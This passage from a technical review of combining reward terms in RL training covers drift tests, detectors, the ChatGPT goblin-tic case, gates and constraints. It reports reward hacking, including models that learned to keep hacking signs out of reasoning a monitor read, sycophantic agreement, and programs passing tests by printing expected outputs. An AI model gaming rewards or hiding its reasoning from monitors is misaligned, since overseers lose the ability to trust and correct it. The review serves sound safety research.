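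| Model | Auxiliary term | Drift, auxiliary term | Drift, correctness | Ratio | Ratio using forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Program under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
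| Qwen3-1.7B | Program under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Program under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Program under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Correctness caused the least drift in all eight comparisons. The auxiliary terms moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far on maths and 12 to 21 times as far on programs.

The direction of the divergence matters because the reverse KL averages over the trained copy's outputs, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's. Suppose training makes a copy give a bare guess half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the reference model guessed once in a thousand answers, the reverse KL is 2.8 per answer and the forward KL is 0.69. If it guessed once in a million, the reverse KL rises to 6.2 but the forward KL stays at 0.69. The forward KL hardly depends on how rare the guess was because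 the reference model's outputs almost never include it.

On Qwen3-4B, the forward KL was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so relying on it would have meant identifying the wrong term as dominant. It is better for detecting when a model stops producing something it used to produce. When Li and colleagues simulated a reference model with two kinds of output and a tuned model that kept only one, the forward KL was 8.31 and the reverse KL was 0.69.

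Low drift does not prove that a term is sound, because a term can reward a bad habit that the reference model already has. In the three-action model, a copy that always takes one action has drifted by minus the log of that action's original probability. One model that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user's stated opinion 91.8% of the time before preference training. By this formula, making it always agree would take a drift of only 0.09, while making a model that solves 6.8% of maths problems solve all of them would take 2.7. Under the test, agreement would therefore count as the more trustworthy term. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee a match with the true reward.

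The maths results also depend on dividing drift by the number of tokens. If the brevity copy of Qwen3-4B wrote nine-token answers and the correctness copy wrote about 300 tokens, their total drifts per answer would be roughly 38 and 300, which would reverse the ranking. Dividing by length is reasonable because a long answer has more tokens on which to differ, but the formula for the three-action model applies to whole answers. Drift from correctness on Qwen3-4B also varied between the two maths settings, at 1.01 in one and 0.52 in the other, so a ratio of 2.8 leaves little margin for error.

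The test requires one extra run per term. With two terms, that means 600 steps of testing before a 500-step joint run. The test also cannot detect a term that dominates through its weight or spread, because GRPO cancels the scale of any reward it optimises alone.

For a learned reward model, developers can look for hidden weights using far fewer resources. Wang and colleagues describe SEAL, a method that uses linear regression to estimate how much features such as positive sentiment add to the score. They class it as an audit for finished models, but it requires only texts and their scores, so developers could run it before training the generative model. It covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

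### Logging the terms during training

Joint training already calculates every term, so recording each one separately takes little extra work. The total alone can be badly misleading. If correctness and negative answers counted equally, the Qwen3-1.7B that Li and colleagues trained on correctness alone would earn an average reward of about 0.17. The version trained on both terms, which had stopped solving problems, would earn about 0.51.

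In the training curves for that model, the auxiliary term rises before correctness falls. A sudden rise in an auxiliary term is therefore the earlier warning, although it can be harmless, as when a model learns the required format. A rising total reward with a falling primary term is stronger evidence. Developers need to keep watching until training ends, since Qwen3-30B-A3B performed normally for most of its run before it collapsed.

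Developers can also calculate each term's correlation with the advantage, which shows what training is currently reinforcing. Ichihara and colleagues derived a formula for this correlation. In the earlier group of four answers, equal weights give correlations of 0.58 for brevity and 0.33 for correctness, so training reinforces brevity more strongly. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correlations are 0.99 for correctness and −0.48 for brevity.

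Groups in which every answer is wrong need to be counted separately. Correctness does not vary within them, so no correlation can be calculated for it, and leaving them out of the average would miss the groups in which brevity alone determines which answers score higher.

A learned term appears in the logs as a single number, so logging terms separately does not show what is happening inside it. Developers can partly make up for this by logging simple features, such as length, as if they were terms. They can also use the Evaluator Stress Tests that Wang and colleagues describe. During training, they alter the format of some outputs and damage the meaning of others, then compare how much the score changes. If format affects the score more than meaning does, a rising score probably reflects presentation.

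Many developers also track the total KL divergence from the reference model. Wang and colleagues point out that it combines all changes into one number regardless of what they mean, so a more sycophantic tone, for example, may barely affect it. Another signal that takes little compute to track is the size of the activations in the model's last layer. According to research they cite, this size drops sharply when a model starts ignoring the prompt and writing a template that earns reward.

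Any of these signals can become unreliable once developers build it into the training objective. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on coding agents in which a monitor read the models' written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training objective, the models continued to exploit the reward but learned to keep signs of this out of their reasoning.

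### Reading a held-out curve

Every logged term can rise while the outputs get worse, so developers also need a measure outside the reward. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) published curves that show how to use one. They left their image generator, FLUX, unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which it makes a picture to raise the picture's aesthetic score. This is the extreme case of over-weighting, because one term has all the weight.

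One plot has the aesthetic score, which is being optimised, on the horizontal axis and a held-out score, either HPS or ImageReward, on the vertical axis. Each curve has a dot for every 100 iterations, up to 500. If successive dots move up and to the right, both scores are improving. If they move down and to the right, the aesthetic score is still rising while the held-out score falls, which is over-optimisation.

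When nothing kept the noise close to its normal distribution, both held-out scores fell steadily as the optimised reward rose, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. The first of the five measured points, at 100 iterations, was therefore the best place to stop. The held-out scores may have peaked even earlier, so a developer would have to measure more often to find the best stopping point.

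When Hwang and colleagues instead optimised PickScore, which covers both visual quality and fit to the prompt, the held-out scores levelled off rather than falling steadily. Past that point, further optimisation does little good or harm by these measures.

Kim and Seo reduced curves of this kind to a single rank correlation between the optimised and held-out scores. This makes it easy to compare many rewards, but a correlation near zero can hide a rise followed by an equal fall. In that case, choosing a stopping point requires the curve itself.

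The held-out measure must also differ enough from the reward, unlike the user ratings in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. HPS and the aesthetic predictor are imperfect checks on each other because both build on CLIP. Fresh human ratings are more independent but too expensive to collect every hundred steps.

### Checking a finished model

After training, the easiest check is to read the highest-scoring outputs, because optimisation concentrates a reward's faults there. The iodine-rich molecules and sulfur chains that scored high on penalised logP would stand out immediately. A milder fault, such as the occasional farewells from Meta's approval-trained models, might not.

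Measuring diversity across outputs helps detect a dominant term when each output looks acceptable by itself. For pictures, developers can use a measure such as DreamSim. For maths answers, they can compare the success rate with one attempt to the rate with four, since a model that repeats the same guess gains little from extra attempts. But low diversity does not prove a fault, because a model that always finds the one correct answer also has little variety.

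Another approach is to compare the finished model with one that people already trust. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* introduced a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly, in 2022. A detector receives a small or medium-sized agent whose behaviour people have judged acceptable, and must classify other agents as acceptable or problematic. The paper's detectors compare the probabilities that the trusted agent and the agent being tested assign to each action in the same situation, then take either the average difference over a run or the range of differences.

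The table shows the AUROC for two of these detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic agent higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is chance.

| Fault in the reward | Agents (problematic) | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
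| Traffic merging, too narrow a domain | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merging, wrong quantity | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID policy, wrong quantity | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The average difference worked best on the two rewards with wrong weights, but the samples are tiny. With seven problematic agents and three acceptable ones, 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. The paper also reports F-1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of problems found. The best F-1 score on that task was 0.824, which a detector could match by flagging all ten agents. No detector did well on every task. The detectors measure how much an agent differs from a trusted one, and an agent can differ by being better.

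In later benchmarks for language models, a judge reads the output instead. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets into 92,761 examples and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 of the open-ended ones. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, at 96.2%, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean outputs, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. Even the lower rate means 35 false alarms per thousand clean outputs, so when faults are rare, an increase in the rate of flags is more informative than any one flag.

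The judges did worse on long tasks in which a model uses tools. The four strongest judges tested on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of such tasks than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets differ from the rest in other ways, such as subject matter and length. The test included padded answers, but sycophancy appears only in a separate multiple-choice part of the benchmark.

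A judge requires neither a trusted model nor access to the internals of the model being checked, but developers who have that access can monitor the internals instead. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and found that signs of reward hacking often appear in the activations before they reach the final output. The experiments used one benchmark and a few model families.

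Developers have to go back to the scores to find which reward term is responsible for a fault, because neither a judge nor an activation monitor identifies it.

### Tracing goblins to one term

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

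Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

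OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward had scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but over the course of training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more common again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics,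 but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction for Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

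Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But the outputs differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, in which case the reward was partly working as intended. A stricter test would replace only the creature word and score the answer again. OpenAI does not report such a test or the size of the difference in scores.

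The evidence points mainly to a flawed term. The reward was supposed to measure a playful, nerdy style, but it also gave higher scores for particular words that nobody had meant to encourage. Removing the signal was a sensible repair, because a lower weight would have left the preference in place. OpenAI does not publish the reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether over-weighting made the habit worse. A large weight may not have been necessary, because mentioning a goblin seldom makes an answer less correct or less safe. Terms for those qualities would score an answer about the same with or without the goblin, so even a lightly weighted personality term could determine which answer scored higher.

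## Which ways of combining the terms keep one from taking over?

Most alternatives to a weighted sum limit how much a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. Suppose an image generator can make three pictures for a prompt. Picture A scores 1.0 for style and 0.1 for quality, B scores 0.6 on both, and C scores 0.3 for style and 0.8 for quality. Style has a weight of 0.7 and quality a weight of 0.3.

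| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| Weighted sum, style counts only up to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |
| Weighted sum, style counts only if quality is at least 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |

Only the sum prefers A here, but most of the other rules would also choose A under different settings. With weights of 0.9 on style and 0.1 on quality, the geometric mean gives A 0.79 and B 0.60. Raising the cap on style from 0.6 to 0.9 gives A 0.66, again more than B, and a gate that requires a quality of only 0.1 lets A through. The geometric mean still tolerates more error in the weights than the sum does. It chooses B for any style weight between about 0.29 and 0.78, while the sum chooses B only between 0.40 and 0.56.

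Some of these rules can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. In the earlier example, each of the two extremes scores zero on one term, so its geometric mean and its lower score are both zero. Ranking by either one selects the compromise, which scores 0.4 on both terms.

### Diminishing returns

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects to adding rewards for two reasons. Several slightly positive scores can mask a critically low one, for example when a reply about an election is politically biased but otherwise good. A gain on an already satisfactory term also counts as much as an equal gain on an unacceptably low one. The paper instead transforms each term before adding, so that gains count for more when the score is low. The cap on style in the table is a crude version of this transformation.

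*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a smooth version for learned rewards. The goal is for the tuned model's outputs to have the same distribution as the reference model's good outputs. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(R/β). If β is 1, setting R to the logarithm of the probability that an output is good gives exactly this distribution.

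They count an output as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. In a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r_ref is the reward of the reference output. The transformed reward is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r, but above it, u quickly levels off towards zero. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference between these two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With β at 1, tuning on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability by ten relative to the first, while tuning on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

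Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of several transformed rewards is the logarithm of the chance that an output is good in every respect. Suppose one answer beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw rewards have the same total for both answers, but under the transformed rewards the balanced answer is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.81 versus 0.446). This interpretation assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements of the two qualities are independent.

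The researchers tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. The reference for helpfulness was the reward that only the best 15% of the untuned model's answers exceed. They trained with many strengths of KL penalty and had a separate model judge the results. At every strength, the transformed sum was better than the raw sum at improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. The raw sum usually lost on one of them, and its results got worse when the model drifted far from the reference model.

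The curve helps only if the scores are spread widely enough to reach the part where it bends. With references of 0.5, applying it directly to the three pictures' scores gives weighted totals of −0.61 for A, −0.64 for B and −0.73 for C, so A still wins. Multiplying the scores by ten first gives −1.21 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.50 for C, so B wins clearly. Bradley–Terry rewards have a natural scale because their differences correspond to preference rates, but aesthetic scores and unit tests have no such scale.

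The log-sigmoid transform only shifts and rescales a term that is always 0 or 1, because a straight line can join any two points. When Li and colleagues applied it to correctness and brevity, a gain of 1 in either term became a gain of 2. GRPO cancels that factor, so the training signal was identical to that of the plain sum, and the same collapse followed. They included the run as a check, and it provides little evidence about how the method works on the learned rewards it was designed for.

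### Multiplying the terms

The weighted geometric mean raises each term to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

G = r₁^(w₁) · r₂^(w₂) · … · r_K^(w_K)

The weights add up to 1. Because G depends on ratios, a fall in quality from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers G by the same proportion as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With the weights above, style would have to rise by 35% to make up for either. A score of zero on any term makes the product zero, however high the others are.

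Chemists often combine this rule with desirability functions, which convert each measured property to a score between 0 and 1. A desirability function for logP might equal 1 for values between 1 and 3 and fall linearly to 0 at 5. A long greasy chain with a logP of 9 would score zero overall. QED, the drug-likeness score that You and colleagues optimised, is a geometric mean of eight such functions, so it can't grow without limit as penalised logP can.

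Much of this protection comes from the desirability functions, not the multiplication. If one term has no upper limit, the product can still grow without limit as long as the other terms stay above zero. For example, Kim and Seo's product of length and non-repetition more than doubled the length of chat answers. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee protection either, since Ahn and colleagues found high-scoring molecules with reactive groups that none of the terms measured.

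Multiplication also exaggerates errors in low scores. If a picture's true quality is 0.01 but it is measured as 0.02, its quality factor is twice what it should be, even before weighting. When most outputs score zero on some term, their products are all zero, and training can't distinguish an output that fails on one term from one that fails on all of them.

Taking the lowest score avoids weights, but it requires the terms to be on comparable scales. If developers measured quality out of ten, picture A would score 1.0 for both style and quality, B would score 0.6 and 6, and C would score 0.3 and 8. The lowest score would then always equal the style score, so A would win. B would still have the highest geometric mean, because changing the scale of one term multiplies every picture's geometric mean by the same number.

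When every term is 0 or 1, the product, the geometric mean and the minimum give the same result. The collapses that Li and colleagues observed when the reward was the lower of two scores therefore apply to all three.

### Thresholds and adjustable weights

Developers can also set a target for a term instead of a weight. Suppose they want the most stylish pictures with an average quality of at least 0.5. A common way to train for this uses a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which is a weight that changes during training:

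R = style + μ·(quality − 0.5)

The multiplier μ rises when average quality is below 0.5 and falls when quality is above 0.5, but never drops below zero. When μ is 0, A has the highest reward. B overtakes A when μ passes 0.8, and C overtakes B when μ passes 1.5. At any moment the reward is an ordinary weighted sum, and updating μ is a way of searching for a suitable weight.

In this example, the model does not settle on B, because B's quality of 0.6 is higher than necessary. μ therefore falls until A scores higher again, and the model may alternate between the two. The best policy under this constraint makes A 20% of the time and B 80%. Its average quality is exactly 0.5 and its average style is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for B alone. A threshold on the average therefore still permits some very poor pictures.

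Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set thresholds where reward terms stop being useful guides. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward term was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's words and phrasing match those of a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

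To find out where each term became misleading, they trained models on one term at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted a separate evaluation score against the term's value. This score rose at first and then fell. They call the term's value at the peak its proxy point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the same procedure for a single learned reward.

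A proxy point for one term may be wrong when training also raises another. If better METEOR scores tend to come with better intent scores, a model trained on both may pass the useful range of one while still approaching the threshold for the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the data from all the runs, with the two terms as horizontal axes and the evaluation score as height. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the peaks found for each term separately, and that pair worked better as thresholds. They attribute the shift to the correlation between the terms, but they tested only one pair of terms, so they could not show how the shift depends on the strength of the correlation. None of their runs had reached the highest point of the surface.

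They then compared several ways to use the thresholds:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Maximise a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty |
| Distance to targets | Minimise the weighted squared distance from both thresholds |
| Lower limits | Stay close to the reference model, with each term at or above its threshold |
| Upper limits | Maximise the weighted sum, with each term at or below its threshold |
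| Exact targets | Stay close to the reference model, with each term equal to its threshold |

The methods with lower limits and exact targets had the best evaluation scores. Exact targets did slightly better at the end, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its threshold with only a lower limit. An exact target allows the multiplier to become negative, so training pushes the term back down. Upper limits worked less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

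Fixed weights were also more sensitive to the length of training. The researchers used ten trial runs to choose the weights for ordinary training and ten to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long with the same settings, exact targets remained more stable than fixed weights. However, the thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the model improve faster but level off at a lower score, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation.

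To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also tried searching for thresholds within one longer run, using the evaluation score to decide which pair to try next. This saved a lot of computation, but some searches stopped at a local peak. They had to start the search near the untuned model's scores because the model could not reach both thresholds in many other pairs.

These results provide limited evidence about larger models. The evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of word overlap and variety, deliberately chosen so that it would eventually fall as each reward rose. The researchers also used this score to set the thresholds, so it was no longer a held-out measure when they compared the methods. They tuned the fixed weights on evaluation results too, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it does not show that people would prefer the constrained model's replies.

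### Was the failed constraint a fair test?

The adjustable weight that failed to prevent collapse in the experiments of Li and colleagues was an adaptation of this method. Their reward was correctness plus ν times brevity, and after each batch they updated ν as follows:

ν ← max(0, ν + 0.05·(0.5 − share of short answers))

This rule requires at least half the answers to be short and sets no minimum for correctness. Few answers were short before training, so ν at first rose from its starting value of 0.5, which made the easy term more influential. ν could never fall below zero, so nothing in the reward discouraged short answers once they had taken over.

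The best-performing version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method would have set a target for correctness as well as brevity, and used a negative multiplier to penalise brevity above its target. It would also have chosen the targets by checking where each term became misleading, and made closeness to the reference model the main objective. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in this run. Their result is good evidence that an adjustable weight is not enough by itself, but it is not a fair test of the original method.

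A more faithful version might still have failed with GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO cancels the weight on brevity, whether a developer or a multiplier set it. Once every answer is short, brevity no longer varies, so even a negative multiplier has no effect. Moskovitz and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which does not rescale rewards within groups of answers to the same prompt. The adaptation did not fail in the brevity runs on two Llama models, where accuracy stayed above 60%.

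Another way to vary a weight is to drop the auxiliary term at random. In Qwen3-4B, this kept the negative-answer term from taking over, but with the brevity term the model's accuracy still fell to 20.3%. When Li and colleagues combined correctness with both auxiliary terms, random dropping did no better than a plain average.

### Paying for one term only when another is satisfied

A gate removes the reward for satisfying an easy term alone. Liu and colleagues call this conditioning. With a threshold t for the primary term, they define the auxiliary reward as

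auxiliary reward = r_aux if r_primary ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

They compared this with lower weights when training a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems. The primary term was correctness, and the auxiliary term gave one point for an answer of no more than 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

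The next table shows the results of keeping both weights at 1 and making the length reward conditional on correctness. The last column is the average over AIME and four other sets of problems.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
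| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on the hardest problems above that of the untrained model while keeping most answers short. With GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it slightly on three of the other four sets, so the average did not change. In both cases, more answers exceeded the length limit. This is to be expected because a gate doesn't reward short answers to problems the model can't solve.

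The gate also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. With the gate, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers. A gate determines which outputs can earn the auxiliary reward, and the weight then controls how much that reward matters among them.

The plain sum did not cause a collapse in these experiments, probably because many correct answers fit into 4,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested a gate where the plain sum had failed badly. With correctness P and an auxiliary term A, both 0 or 1, their reward is

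R = P·(1 + λ·A) / (1 + λ)

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. When λ is 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. In the earlier group of four answers, the long correct one now has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get 0, so the group no longer reinforces short guesses.

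Their second theorem covers the same three-action model in which equal credit for both terms always led to the auxiliary action. With the gate, GRPO's average updates instead drive the probability of the primary action to 1 from any starting point. This holds for every positive λ, as long as the compatibility η is below 1 and the primary success rate ρ is above 0.

The proof relies on two facts. An output that fails the primary term earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The primary action also earns more on average than the auxiliary action, by

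gap = (1 − η)·ρ / (1 + λ)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the primary action earns 0.505 and the auxiliary action earns 0.1. Equal credit led to the auxiliary action after 10,235 updates. From the same starting point, the gate brought the primary action to 99% after 395 updates. However, the theorem doesn't limit how many updates this can take. When success is rare and most outputs that satisfy either term satisfy both, the gap in reward is tiny, and one calculated example took 1.2 million updates.

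The training results follow the theorem closely. The table gives the share of problems solved within four attempts.

| Model and auxiliary term | Correctness only | Plain average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 48.1% | 13.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 63.4% | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 48.1% | 2.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 63.4% | 4.1% | 63.2% |
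| Qwen3-1.7B, program under 60 ms | 32.5% | 9.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, program under 60 ms | 59.3% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answers | 92.6% | 7.5% | 93.6% |

The gated reward with the brevity term produced answers 33% shorter than correctness alone did for the smaller Qwen model and 44% shorter for the larger one. The programs also ran 11–14% faster. The Llama models lost more accuracy, scoring 63–66% on a single attempt with the gated reward, compared with 76.6% with correctness alone.

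Some of the reduction in length came from wrong answers. After gated training, 38.6% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate never rewarded these answers directly. The model probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve, then was also brief on problems it could not. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied between 0.25 and 4.

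### What a gate costs

A gate provides no training signal on prompts where the model never satisfies the primary term. If every answer is wrong, a clear, well-organised attempt gets the same reward as gibberish. This matters most early in training, when a model fails most of the hard problems. Verma's search agent, for example, collapsed without its auxiliary terms.

Developers can reduce this drawback by setting a lower threshold or giving partial credit on the primary term, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. They can also leave compatible terms outside the gate. In a programming experiment with three terms, Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only when the program passed every test but always rewarded code that ran without errors. With GDPO, adding the ungated term cut the share of faulty programs on one set of problems from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate hardly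 changed. On another set, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%, even though the added term was fairly compatible with passing the tests.

A threshold also makes the reward jump suddenly. With the gate from the opening table, a picture with perfect style earns 0.147 if its quality is 0.49 and 0.85 if its quality is 0.50. A small measurement error can therefore add or remove most of the reward. Gates work better with exact checks, such as a comparison with a known answer, than with noisy learned scores.

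Outputs that fail the gate should also get the lowest reward. If training ignores them instead, the model can produce more of them, as happened with the doubtful crystals in Prakash and colleagues' work.

Gates also require someone to decide which term comes first. This is easy for maths, where a short wrong answer has little value, but harder for an image generator whose users want both an accurate picture and an attractive one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover tasks with several primary terms or none that deserves priority. Developers could require outputs to pass on several terms, but fewer outputs would then earn any reward.

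If the primary term is flawed, a gate amplifies the flaw. If developers mistakenly put negative answers first and correctness second, then with λ at 1 a wrong negative answer would score 0.5 and a correct positive answer would score 0, whereas a plain average would score them equally. More subtly, a program that passes its tests by printing the expected outputs is likely to be short and fast, so a gate that relies on those tests would give it every bonus.

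### Safety as a limit

A constraint often describes what people want from safety better than a weight does. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer, and the model keeps getting more reward for extra caution after its answers are safe enough. With a constraint, the developers set how safe the answers must be and reward helpfulness within that limit. Once the model meets the requirement, it gains nothing by refusing a harmless request.

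Constraints can also adapt when a new reward weakens an old one, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A fixed weight would not correct this, but a multiplier on a safety constraint would rise until safety recovered, provided that the model could meet the requirement and the developers measured it accurately. If no policy can meet the requirement, the multiplier keeps rising and the constraint eventually outweighs every other term, unless the developers limit the multiplier, as Moskovitz and colleagues did.

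Most constrained methods set a target only for the average score, which is a more serious problem for safety than for style. In the three-picture example, the best policy met its quality target while making the worst picture one time in five. If the scores measured safety, the model could meet the same target while giving a dangerous answer to one request in five. Developers can instead limit the share of answers that fall below a minimum level of safety, so that very safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. They can also use a gate that gives the lowest reward to any unsafe answer, however helpful it is.

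Both approaches depend on the safety score being accurate near the threshold. The most helpful answers that a constraint allows are often only just safe enough, so optimisation tends to move the model towards answers where a small error in the score matters most. A threshold stricter than necessary leaves room for such errors, but the model will then refuse some requests it could have answered safely.

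## How far does limiting the optimisation help?

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training pursues it. The usual limit is the KL penalty, but its coefficient β is itself a weight that developers can get wrong. Suppose that an image generator makes three kinds of picture for a prompt. An ordinary picture scores 0.2 for style and 0.8 for quality, a better one scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a degenerate one scores 1.0 and 0. Before tuning, they make up 89.9%, 10% and 0.1% of the output. If style mistakenly has a weight of 2 and quality a weight of 1, their rewards are 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0. The exponential-tilt formula then gives the best possible tuned model for each β:

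| β | Ordinary | Better | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 73.4% | 22.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 19.5% | 16.0% | 64.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 99.9% |

The model learns almost nothing when β is large, and the style term dominates when β is small. The better picture's share of the output peaks at about 26%, when β is about 0.14, and at that point almost one picture in five is degenerate.

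### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring over-optimisation normally requires many fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

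They used two methods of optimisation. One was proximal policy optimisation, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

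reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. At a divergence of 16, the gain is back to zero.

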